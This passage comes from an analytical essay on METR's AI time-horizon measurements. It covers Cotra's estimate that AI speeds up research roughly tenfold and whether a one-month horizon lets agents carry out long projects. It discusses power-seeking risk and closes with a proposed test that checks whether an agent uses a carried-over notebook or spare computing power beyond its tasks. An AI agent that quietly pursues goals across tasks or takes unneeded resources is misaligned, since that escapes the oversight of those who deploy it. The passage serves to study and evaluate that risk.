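The finding that the pace of progress had roughly doubled is based on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the main measure that METR could publish. Cotra works backward from that figure to the threat scenario. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so if better algorithms account for the whole doubling, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so a speedup of two to three times needs four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

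In 2025, METR set its threshold for automated AI research at a tenfold speedup. If Cotra is right, the scenario that a 20-hour horizon was supposed to exclude is arriving while the public horizon is about 40 hours, far short of a month. Her estimate is fragile, however. Lorica reports that METR's doubling could be a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Using 1.4 in Cotra's calculation gives a labor speedup of only about three, before the adjustment for harder ideas. METR's trial with developers also cast doubt on estimates like those in the informal reports.

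None of this evidence shows agents planning for themselves. Anthropic's researchers assign the work, and AI could speed them up tenfold without any agent pursuing an objective for longer than one task lasts. The risk in this scenario is that more capable successors would arrive quickly, leaving people little time to find out how those successors are disposed to behave.

### Whether a month is long enough

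Some people in the debate over time horizons argue that task length stops mattering at about a month, because an agent that could reliably do whatever a person can do in a month would be no more limited by task length than people are. People manage a five-year project by dividing it up, writing things down and holding meetings rather than keeping it all in their heads. When someone leaves, a successor can catch up in a few weeks. If a project can continue through a complete change of staff, a series of agents with good notes could presumably do it too. Cotra makes a similar argument for a horizon of about 80 hours.

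Much depends on the word "reliably". Suppose a one-year project consists of 12 one-month stages, and a failure at any stage ruins it.

| Success rate at each one-month stage | Chance of completing the year |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 7% |
| 95% | 54% |
| 99% | 89% |

Real projects are more forgiving, because someone can usually notice a failed stage and repeat it. But the argument clearly requires more reliability than a 50% horizon of one month. METR's figure is also based on well-defined tasks done by people who are new to them. The claim is fairly plausible for a month of well-specified research that a person could do alone at a computer, but less so for a month of an experienced manager's work, because the manager relies on years of learning that may not fit into notes. If agents can't keep learning as they work, a series of one-month agents might never finish some projects, however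 reliable each agent is.

For the power-seeking argument, growth in task length from one minute to one month is strong evidence about whether an agent can carry out a plan with many dependent steps. Growth from one month to one year would add much less, because the main uncertainty by then would be what the agent does with that ability. Timing people on year-long tasks would also be nearly impossible. METR would learn more from the same effort by giving an agent a month of short, unrelated jobs, with a notebook it could carry from one to the next and spare computing power that none of the jobs required. METR could then check what the agent wrote in the notebook and whether it used the spare computing power.
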